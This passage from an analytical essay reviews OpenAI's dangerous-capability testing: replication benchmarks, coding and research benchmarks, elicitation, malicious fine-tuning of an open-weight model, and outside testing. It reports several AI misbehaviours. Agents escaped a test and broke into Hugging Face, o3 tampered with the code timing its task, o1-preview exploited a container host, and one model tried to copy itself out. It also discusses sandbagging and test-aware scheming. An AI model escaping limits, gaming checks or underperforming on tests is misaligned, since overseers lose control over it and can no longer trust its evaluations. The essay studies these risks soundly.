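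AISI tested replication more directly with RepliBench, a benchmark released in April 2025, the same month OpenAI called the threat models immature. Its 20 task families cover obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, copying a model onto new computers, and persisting there. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest version of each.

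These results do not show that Claude could reliably do any particular part, because one success in ten attempts was enough to count. AISI found that models could rent servers from cloud providers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. It concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replication.

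Later the same year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests used controlled, simplified environments, so a model would not necessarily succeed 60% of the time in the real world. The results are still the clearest published evidence of rapid improvement, and AISI collected them during the period when OpenAI dropped its own suite from its system cards.

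RepliBench shows that testers can measure the parts of replication across several companies' models, which answers half of OpenAI's argument. It does not establish how a replicating model would cause severe harm, which OpenAI also requires of a Tracked Category. Leaving ARA as a Research Category was therefore defensible, but a lack of suitable tests does not explain why OpenAI stopped reporting results.

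### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. The replication suite tested only whether models could carry out instructions. OpenAI gave them an account or a machine, told them what to build and checked whether they had built it. The break-in would not count as ARA under version 2 anyway, because the agents relied on hacking.

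OpenAI's cybersecurity tests came closer to measuring the skill involved. But the models had permission to attack the simulated networks in Cyber Range, so a high score did not show whether a model would try to break into a real company during a test.

In an Apollo Research experiment described in the GPT-4.5 system card, the model had an opportunity to copy itself out of its environment and tried to in 2% of cases. OpenAI stressed that this took a lot of encouragement. Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs and to be creative and proactive, and had given it a hidden place to write down its reasoning. The low rate under such pressure looked reassuring for GPT-4.5, but the result applied to one weaker model in an artificial situation.

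METR had also caught o3 cheating without any such encouragement. In one task, the model had to make software run faster, and in five of 24 attempts it successfully tampered with the code that measured the software's speed. OpenAI put the rate of attempted cheating across all of METR's tasks at roughly 1%. Changing a timer inside a test is far less serious than breaking into another company, but both involve a model going outside the task it was given, and METR saw this behavior more than a year before the break-in.

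OpenAI's September 2024 system card for o1-preview describes a hacking exercise in which the target machine had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured system that controlled the test's containers, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless troubleshooting but also saw elements of power seeking in it, because the model had gained extra access to reach a goal that was otherwise impossible.

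OpenAI had described the general danger in version 2 of its framework, warning that a model able to work independently for long periods and to bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a test from other systems) or monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The system cards discussed here contained no score for that combination of abilities before July 2026. OpenAI's tests with decoy targets, and Irregular's test of breaking the kinds of software used to contain models, appeared in the Astra card two months after the break-in.

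## Tests of software engineering and AI research

In April 2025, OpenAI kept binding thresholds for only one part of its old autonomy category, AI self-improvement. The worry is that a model able to do AI research could help build a better model, which could do even better research, until progress becomes too fast for the people meant to check it. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) warned in *MLE-bench* that agents able to improve their own training code could advance leading models much faster than human researchers do.

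Much of the daily work of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a computer can check a good deal of it. OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed to study catastrophic risks, therefore built programming tests to help assess whether models could improve themselves, since letting a model rebuild itself would be unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) states that a key goal of Preparedness's autonomy work is to measure whether and when models could automate the job of an OpenAI research engineer.

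### What High and Critical mean for self-improvement

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise it if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if the company achieved a generation's improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

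These definitions concern what a whole organisation gets done, whereas a benchmark measures one model on one kind of task. A model could pass every coding test and hardly speed up research if the researchers were mostly waiting for computing power, while a model with mediocre scores could save them weeks by doing the tedious parts reliably. Low scores on these tests are fairly good evidence that a model is far from High, but high scores don't establish that it has reached that level.

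### Repairing real software

SWE-bench, which researchers outside OpenAI released in 2023, uses problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and must change the code to fix the problem. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. One set failed before the project's developers fixed the problem themselves and should now pass, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if its code passes both sets.

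OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench as evidence for the Medium level of autonomy but found that some tasks were close to impossible. In one task, a user reported that a setting had no effect, but the hidden test required the program to display a warning with the exact wording that the developers had agreed on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company screened out tasks with vague instructions or unfair tests. It had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each one. A single serious objection excluded a task. The developers objected to the instructions in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks and published them with all the ratings and the instructions for raters.

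These 500 tasks have no measured human score. The developers instead estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task: under 15 minutes for 196 of them, and more than an hour for only 45. Even a perfect score would therefore be little evidence that a model can do work that takes days.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. OpenAI acknowledged that the new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones. The scaffold, the software around a model, could affect scores more than the choice of tasks. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold.

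The Preparedness team supported the work, and later system cards describe the result as Preparedness's own. The authors included Madry and two creators of the original benchmark.

### Training models for Kaggle medals

MLE-bench, from October 2024, is closer to AI research because the agent has to train models. Its tasks are 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the model that makes the best predictions from a dataset. In one, competitors had to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines would degrade.

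The agent gets the competition's description and data, a computer with one graphics processor, and 24 hours. It must train a separate model to make the predictions and may not produce them from its own knowledge. Chan and colleagues compared the results with the original entrants' scores in each competition and awarded medals by Kaggle's rules.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
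|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 extra teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one per 500 extra teams |

The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. A score near 100% would be extraordinary, since only nine people have ever won medals in 75 or more Kaggle competitions.

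The best system, o1-preview with the AIDE scaffold, won a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It averaged seven gold medals across the 75 competitions, and a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues cautioned that the comparison is imperfect, because the agent had newer methods than many of the original competitors and faced slightly different data. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, which was built for Kaggle competitions, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds.

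o1-preview's score rose from 16.9% with one attempt at each competition to 34.1% with eight. If the model had a 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won at least one medal in about 77% of them (1 − 0.831⁸). The much lower actual figure suggests that o1-preview could win medals fairly often in some competitions and hardly ever in most. Chan and colleagues observed that agents did well where a standard approach worked but struggled to find bugs and recover from mistakes. When they gave GPT-4o a second graphics processor, they found no attempt to use it in the runs they read.

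Winning solutions to many of these competitions are online, so a model might remember them from training. GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of data from one well-known competition. To check whether familiarity raised scores, the researchers rewrote all 75 descriptions to make the competitions hard to recognise. GPT-4o scored 8.4% on the rewritten versions and 8.5% on the originals. This suggests that its score didn't depend much on recognising the competitions, but the result doesn't cover later models.

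A more lasting limitation is that Kaggle supplies a clear question, clean data and a way to measure success. Chan and colleagues noted that real AI research may not start with any of these. *FML-bench* (2025), a rival benchmark, makes the related criticism that MLE-bench rewards managing data and formatting submissions, which may draw attention away from understanding machine learning.

OpenAI released the code for preparing the data and grading submissions, but not its own system for running many agents at once. One run of the benchmark takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time. According to the GPT-4.5 system card, the Preparedness team developed the benchmark.

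In that card, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all scored 11%, lower than o1-preview's score in the original study. OpenAI gave no reason. Four such different models are unlikely to be equally good at machine learning, so the scaffold or the computing setup may have limited them all. Better agent software can also raise scores without any new work by OpenAI. *The FM Agent* (2025) reports that an agent developed outside OpenAI beat every other system in its comparison on every measure it used, across all 75 competitions.

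### Paid freelance programming

Preparedness developed SWE-Lancer in early 2025 to measure programming using real freelance jobs, each valued at what the client paid the person who completed it. That person's success is the only human baseline.

According to the GPT-4.5 card, the benchmark has two kinds of task. In the coding tasks, the model must fix a bug or add a feature. Professional engineers wrote tests that operate the finished program much as a user would, and each set of tests went through three independent reviews. This makes it harder for a model to pass with a fix that works only in isolation, or to fail because of an arbitrary detail of its code. In the management tasks, the model must pick the best of several proposed solutions to a problem.

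GPT-4.5 completed 20% of the coding tasks and 44% of the management tasks in SWE-Lancer Diamond. It earned $41,625 from coding and $144,500 from management, out of a possible $500,800. More than three-quarters of its earnings came from the management tasks, which involved choosing among other people's solutions. The combined total makes its programming look better than it was, because a model that picked at random from four proposals would be right a quarter of the time, while one that wrote random code would earn nothing.

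SWE-Lancer's dollar figures are easy to grasp but don't show what a model could earn in a real market. A freelancer also has to find clients, ask them what they want and deal with their complaints, and the benchmark doesn't test any of this.

### Replicating research papers

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing research itself. The researchers chose 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, and asked models to reproduce the results. Models received each paper with some clarifications from its authors, and had to write all the code from scratch, including a script to run the experiments. They could search the web but could not use the authors' code. Models used forbidden material in ten of 646 runs, which the researchers scored as zero.

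After the model finishes, the graders run its script on a fresh computer to tell real results from numbers the model typed in. They then apply a rubric written with one of the paper's authors. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, each marked as met or not met. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper.

The rubric groups these requirements into larger parts and weights each requirement and part by importance. In this invented example, a paper claims that a new training method makes an image classifier more accurate than an old method does, and a follow-up experiment explains why.

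| Part of the paper | Requirement | Met? | Share of final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods (weight 2) | Code for the new method is correct (weight 3) | Yes | 25% |
| | Code for the old method is correct (weight 1) | No | 8.3% |
| Main experiment (weight 3) | Code for the experiment is correct (weight 1) | Yes | 12.5% |
| | The experiment ran (weight 1) | Yes | 12.5% |
| | The new method is more accurate (weight 2) | No | 25% |
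| Follow-up (weight 1) | Code for the experiment is correct (weight 1) | No | 4.2% |
| | The experiment ran (weight 1) | No | 4.2% |
| | The result matches the paper (weight 2) | No | 8.3% |

The methods score 3 out of 4, or 75%. The main experiment scores 2 out of 4, or 50%, and the follow-up scores nothing. The replication score is the weighted average of the three parts:

*(2 × 75% + 3 × 50% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 6 = 50%*

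The submission gets half marks although it has reproduced neither of the paper's findings. Starace and colleagues gave partial credit so that the benchmark would show gradual progress. A model that averages 21% may therefore not have fully replicated any of the papers.

In the main experiment, each agent had up to 12 hours to replicate research. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2% and GPT-4o 4.1%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming that they had finished or couldn't go on. When the researchers prevented o1 from stopping and prompted it to work in small steps, its score rose to 24.4%. The same change lowered Claude's score to 16.1%, so which of the two models did better depended on the instructions.

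For a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for doctorates in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, and the best attempt counted. On three of the papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first, but its score levelled off after about an hour, and the people overtook it after a day. They could use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so the comparison probably overstates how far o1 was behind an unaided expert.

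An autograder based on o3-mini marked the submissions, because an expert would need tens of hours to grade each one. It agreed with human graders on about 83% of individual requirements. If its errors were equally likely on met and unmet requirements, a submission that met none would score about 17%. The weakest model averaged only 2.6%, so the autograder evidently gives undeserved credit less often than that. Its errors may matter more for submissions that look plausible but are wrong.

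OpenAI released the papers' rubrics, the code and a set of human-graded submissions for testing other autograders, and kept some other papers for internal use. A full run with o1 cost about $8,000 before grading, so the company also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which checks only whether the code looks correct. The invented submission above would score 75% on it. o1 scored 43.4%, and its results on individual papers correlated only weakly with those on the full test. Outside researchers have used the cheaper version anyway. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for instance, runs agents on a small subset of it and stops each one after an hour.

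The paper identifies its authors only as OpenAI staff, but five of the six lead authors of SWE-bench Verified are among them.

### Tests taken from OpenAI's own work

Three more tests use internal OpenAI material. The easiest has 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on the company's interviews for research engineers. By early 2025, models scored around 80% on both parts. OpenAI pointed out that an interview tests work lasting about an hour, while real research projects take a month to more than a year.

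In the OpenAI PRs test, the model must reproduce changes that employees made to the company's code. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that colleagues review before accepting it. The model gets the original code and a written description of the task, and hidden tests check its work. These tasks are closer to the job described in the High threshold than bug reports from public projects are, and models are unlikely to have seen the answers. OpenAI did not let the deep research model browse the web during the test, to avoid leaking its code.

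OpenAI added a harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, in the GPT-5 system card in August 2025. It consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in a model's performance. The model being tested can look through the code and the records of the failed run, and must explain what went wrong. It is not told where the fault is, so this is a better test of research skill than carrying out a written request. But with only 20 questions, each one changes the score by five percentage points.

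OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 Low and deep research Medium in autonomy in the same month, so their results are useful for judging the tests.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, multiple choice | 80% | About 80% |
| Interview, coding | 79% | 79% |
| MLE-bench | 11% | 11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | About 68% |
| SWE-Lancer, coding | 20% | About 46% |
| SWE-Lancer, management | 44% | About 51% |
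| OpenAI PRs | Not stated | 35 points above GPT-4.5 |

The interview questions and MLE-bench showed no difference between the two models. Every test that showed one required the model to work in a large existing codebase. OpenAI based deep research's Medium rating on SWE-bench Verified. The gap on that test probably didn't come only from familiarity with the questions, since the gaps on SWE-Lancer and the private OpenAI PRs were similar.

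### How SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful

GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, but it had risen only six points in the previous six months. OpenAI investigated the slowdown and published its findings in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

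- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the instructions never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions had not requested. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If a model could pass none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could earn fairly would be about 84%, only three points above the record. In 2024, OpenAI thought its screening was probably too strict and expressed high confidence in the tasks that remained. But the three developers who screened each task missed faults that six developers later found, using a strong model's failures to decide where to look.

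Some models had memorized information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. Its reasoning on one of them drew on memorized release notes that named a setting the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models from different companies had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

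Unfair tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 33% to 81% reflects better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It later audited that one too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both audits, including the one that undermined its own work. Given their findings, a public coding score is now weak evidence for a risk rating unless someone has read through the failures and checked for memorised answers.

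### The "automated research intern"

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal Altman had set the previous autumn. *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

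The claim does not rest on any of the benchmarks above. OpenAI measured how its own research staff used coding agents:

- By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 worth of computing on agents per day, at the prices customers pay. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
- The organisation's agents did 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day that a person worked. Until June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's.
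- Each person running experiments ran more of them than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting.
- Between January and July, agents succeeded more often at the tasks that researchers gave them, across several levels of difficulty. An AI classifier judged the outcomes.

The 3.1 figure is less impressive than it sounds because an agent-workday is just eight hours of running time. A single agent left on around the clock completes three a day, whether or not it produces anything useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* makes a similar point, that the number reflects how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI acknowledged another weakness, in the count of experiments. The company had much more computing power than in 2025, which alone would let people run more experiments.

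Success rates are the most relevant evidence, and they support a narrower claim. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI gave no success rate in the text of its announcement for tasks lasting several days, though its definition includes them. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may well be the open-ended ones, where the agent's work is hardest to judge.

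Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. That is a fair description of the process, but OpenAI also published figures that make the achievement look smaller, including the intervention rate and the very small share of agents' output spent on high-level planning. It called its methods preliminary and expected overall research to speed up less than the individual measures suggest. An outside evaluator with access to the same records could settle more of the dispute than another announcement from OpenAI.

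### Does an intern meet the High threshold?

The names suggest that a research "intern" would fall short of a "mid-career engineer", but it is less clear whether the system's abilities would. A system that does a few days' skilled work on request is much more useful than most interns, and OpenAI's researchers can run several copies at once. However, a capable mid-career engineer wouldn't need someone to step in during most half-day tasks.

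OpenAI gave no rating for AI self-improvement in the announcement. It also did not mention self-improvement among the release's main safety points in the overview of the Astra system card, published three days earlier. If Astra had been the first model to reach High in that category, OpenAI would presumably have said so in the overview.

To apply the threshold properly, OpenAI would need to compare its researchers' output with output in 2024. The announcement does not include that comparison. Its count of experiments begins in 2025, and most of its other figures cover only 2026. OpenAI could ask researchers to do some projects with agents and others without them, but researchers working without agents would only roughly resemble the 2024 workforce, because their tools and habits have changed since then.

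In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI had classified models as High when it could no longer rule out that they had reached that level. Under the same approach to self-improvement, to keep the research intern below High, OpenAI would have to argue that it helps each researcher less than a good engineer would. The intervention rate could be part of that argument, but OpenAI's statement that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" suggests the opposite. OpenAI should have explained how the milestone related to the threshold, since it announced the milestone so prominently.

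A High rating in self-improvement would have changed little for Astra, because the only safeguard the framework requires at that level is strong security, which the model's cybersecurity rating already required. A Critical rating would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The automated researcher planned for 2028 would still work under human supervision, so it might not meet the definition of Critical, but it would be much closer to it. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself.

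Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post at the same time describing new dangers from faster progress. Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and supported mandatory safety rules.

OpenAI's data show one difficulty with slowing AI development through rules about individual models. After the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the share of graphics processors running reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A self-improvement rating applies to one model, so researchers barred from using that model can move its computing power to another.

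## How far the reported results can be trusted

When OpenAI rates a model below a threshold, it relies largely on what the model failed to do in tests. But the model may have failed because the testers prompted it badly, gave it too few attempts or used an unfinished version, or because it recognised the test and behaved differently.

### What the system cards disclose about elicitation

In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI said it had tried various ways of bringing out the model's abilities, "including custom training where relevant", but did not say which tests this applied to. The only version it described training for a particular danger was the research-only model in the biology trial, which was trained to stop refusing requests. That is different from teaching it to hack, and the card doesn't mention a version of GPT-4o trained to be better at hacking or replication.

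The card lists the tools, the rounds of tool use and the number of attempts for the hacking exercises, but it doesn't report how much work went into the prompts for the persuasion tests. Readers therefore can't judge whether better prompts would have moved the text result well past borderline.

GPT-4o solved 63% of coding questions from OpenAI's research interviews with one attempt and 95% with 100 attempts. Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can recognise a correct answer. The higher figure is more relevant to a hacker, who can run each piece of code and keep the one that works, than to a novice with 100 different laboratory procedures, who has no quick way to check them.

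Steven Adler led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI before he left, according to Lawfare's short biography, *Steven Adler*. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, written while the beta framework was in force, he argued that companies underestimate risk if they never test versions trained for a specific dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon. He praised OpenAI as the only company that had committed to such tests, but found little public evidence that it was doing them.

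One reader replied that a model's most capable version doesn't exist at release, because people keep building better scaffolds. That is why OpenAI treats scores as lower bounds, but a company should still test any stronger version that it already has or could build.

After OpenAI dropped its general commitment to fine-tuned testing in April 2025, CyberScoop quoted Adler as saying that this was better than keeping the commitment and not following it. OpenAI's later *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments of leading models increasingly need to disclose, among other things, the system tested, its access to tools and the evaluation harness (the software that runs the test).

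### Training an open-weight model to be dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the kind of test Adler had asked for, on an open-weight model. A developer can't take back such a model after releasing it, and anyone can download and retrain it, so testing only the released version would reveal little about what an attacker could do with the model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process they called malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from High capability in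 that area and that extra training would not help much.

The work had three parts:

- **Removing refusals.** The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up.
- **Biology.** They trained the model to answer questions while browsing the web, using public and internal biology datasets. Early experiments showed that it was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained the model to find them.
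- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on capture-the-flag exercises in a coding environment. They kept the professional-level exercises for the final test, along with five simulated networks.

Before this training, gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. Afterwards it scored above the expert baseline.

The extra training had less effect elsewhere. The model still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but did worse than o3 on the other internal biology tests and in cybersecurity. On four tests from SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. Taking the most common answer from many attempts did not improve its biology scores.

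According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

Wallace and colleagues conceded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models already offered. They acknowledged that they had not fine-tuned the competing open models and so had underestimated their capabilities. This errs on the side of caution, since it may make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it is. They also admitted that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had, as a safeguard, roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's early training and had not done the same for o4-mini.

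The conclusion that the fine-tuned gpt-oss is below High depends heavily on o3's rating, because the argument is that o3 is below High and the fine-tuned model is no stronger. But OpenAI had just begun treating ChatGPT agent as High, although it was much like o3 except at searching. If o3's rating was too low, the comparison would underrate gpt-oss too.

OpenAI asked outside groups to review its method, since few of them could afford to repeat the training. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI had told reviewers to propose only changes it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights. One urgent recommendation was to do more checks on ProtocolQA. OpenAI found that an earlier version of that test had overstated performance, corrected it, and retested all the models.

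OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's table lists eight. METR considered five of the six urgent ones fully implemented, all except its request for clear criteria for a High rating.

### The version tested and the time allowed

Testing a model before it is finished can reveal dangers earlier, but the results may describe a slightly different model from the final one. OpenAI usually tests both during training and after it, as it did with GPT-4o, which had a final round of tests before launch. The fine-tuning study of gpt-oss used a near-final checkpoint (a version saved during training), and Wallace and colleagues warned that its scores were not exactly comparable with those in the model card. OpenAI had given a similar warning about o1.

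The final round of tests protects the public only if the company has time to act on the results. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported complaints from three anonymous OpenAI employees that the company had rushed GPT-4o's tests to meet a May launch date. Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* relays one employee's claim that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the process had been stressful for staff.

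In April 2025 the Financial Times made a broader allegation, which Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises as a cut in testing time from months to days. The account relied on eight people familiar with the matter and covered both OpenAI staff and outside groups, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person testing a model at the time called the change "reckless".

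When a reporter asked about the story, a company spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework and its growing suite of automated tests. Automation can speed up question sets and hacking exercises, which computers can run in parallel, but it can't shorten a trial in which people learn laboratory work over eight weeks. A company with only days to test each model before release will therefore tend to rely on the tests that are least like real misuse, unless it runs the slower studies on earlier models and uses their results to interpret the fast tests.

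Some of OpenAI's own figures are less alarming than the Financial Times's. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies' safety practices, that at least one outside evaluator of o3 had continuous access for more than two weeks. The evaluators received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. The two-week figure doesn't contradict the Financial Times, because the survey asked for the longest access any evaluator had, and others may have had only days.

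### What a score says about a threshold

Even a perfectly measured score is rarely enough to determine a rating. To judge from a protocol-debugging score how much a model would help novices, OpenAI has to make assumptions about who would use the model, what else they would need and how often they would succeed.

METR asked OpenAI to publish these assumptions, or at least to say which expert baselines a model would have to beat. It noted that o3 had beaten the baselines on three of four biology tests, so the fourth, ProtocolQA, seemed especially important to the rating. METR reports that OpenAI first described a "holistic process" and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. OpenAI did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

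Setting a threshold in advance is valuable because it stops a company from changing it after seeing the score. Outsiders can be sure of this only if someone outside the company has a copy of the threshold. METR suggested a compromise in which OpenAI could update its thresholds as tests change, but would share them with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that used them.

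Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that doing well on their simulated networks would not guarantee a High rating, but doing badly was strong evidence that a model lacked necessary skills. This distinction is reasonable, but it does not always hold.

Suppose reviewers start with a 30% estimate that a model has crossed a threshold. A model that has crossed it would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and a model that hasn't would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has crossed the threshold becomes:

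*(0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 5%*

Now suppose that poor elicitation lets a dangerous model pass only 70% of the time.

| Quality of elicitation | Chance of being over the threshold after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 5% |
| Poor | 33% | 24% |

If elicitation is good, passing a dangerous-capability test only modestly raises the estimate of how dangerous a model is. Failing the test is very reassuring if elicitation is good, but hardly changes the estimate if it is poor. A rating below High therefore depends much more on the quality of the testing than a High rating does.

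### Models that recognise a test

A model might also recognise a test and fail on purpose, which is a form of sandbagging.

OpenAI's best published evidence on test awareness comes from a study of a related problem, scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several leading models, and that they tested a method for reducing it.

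Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that rare but serious failures remained, and that models often became more aware that they were being evaluated. This awareness can suppress visible scheming without changing a model's aims, so when bad behaviour becomes less common in tests, researchers can't immediately tell whether the model has improved or has become better at recognising tests.

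This is evidence about how models behave, and it doesn't show that any model lowered its score on a biology or hacking test. To do that, a model would have to recognise the test, have some reason to do badly, and hide the attempt. GPT-4o probably couldn't have done this. Apollo gave it 14 tasks on reasoning about itself and others. It was strong at answering questions about other people's beliefs but weak at using such reasoning while carrying out a task. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming.

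In December 2024, Apollo Research reported that several leading models could scheme when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal (*Scheming research*). Low scores from later models therefore need to be backed by separate evidence that the models were performing as well as they could.

OpenAI partly addresses the risk that a model will deliberately underperform on tests by letting testers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, where a plan to underperform might be visible. The company gave several outside groups this access for GPT-5. Its study with Apollo also relied heavily on chains of thought, but the researchers warned that some training methods could make them less informative.

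The other answer is to train the model on tasks like those in the test and reward it for success, which makes it harder for the model to keep holding back. This is a second reason to test fine-tuned models, as Adler wanted. High scores don't raise the same worry, because a working attack on a real browser proves that the model can produce one, whether or not it detected the test.

### What outside testers received in 2024 and 2025

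Outside testing could reveal weak elicitation or a poorly chosen threshold, but only if the testers have enough access and can publish what they find. METR and Apollo became involved too late to influence the release of GPT-4o's text version. In August 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI would let the US AI Safety Institute test its next frontier model early. Apollo tested o1 before public deployment and published a paper with additional results alongside the system card, according to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024).

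Outside testers had considerably better access to o3 in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given early versions to the US government's AI institute, for tests in cybersecurity and biology, and to its British counterpart, which also tested chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. METR, Apollo and the security company Pattern Labs tested the model too. At the deepest level of access, testers could use a model that had no safety filters and had not been trained to refuse requests. Their request limit was higher than an ordinary customer's.

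In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. All of the models were already public, so the results could not have influenced the decisions to release them.

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) describes OpenAI's terms for outside testers. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and payment never depends on the findings. Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they write before publication to protect confidential information and check facts. According to excerpts from its contracts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything a tester creates or discovers by using those models.

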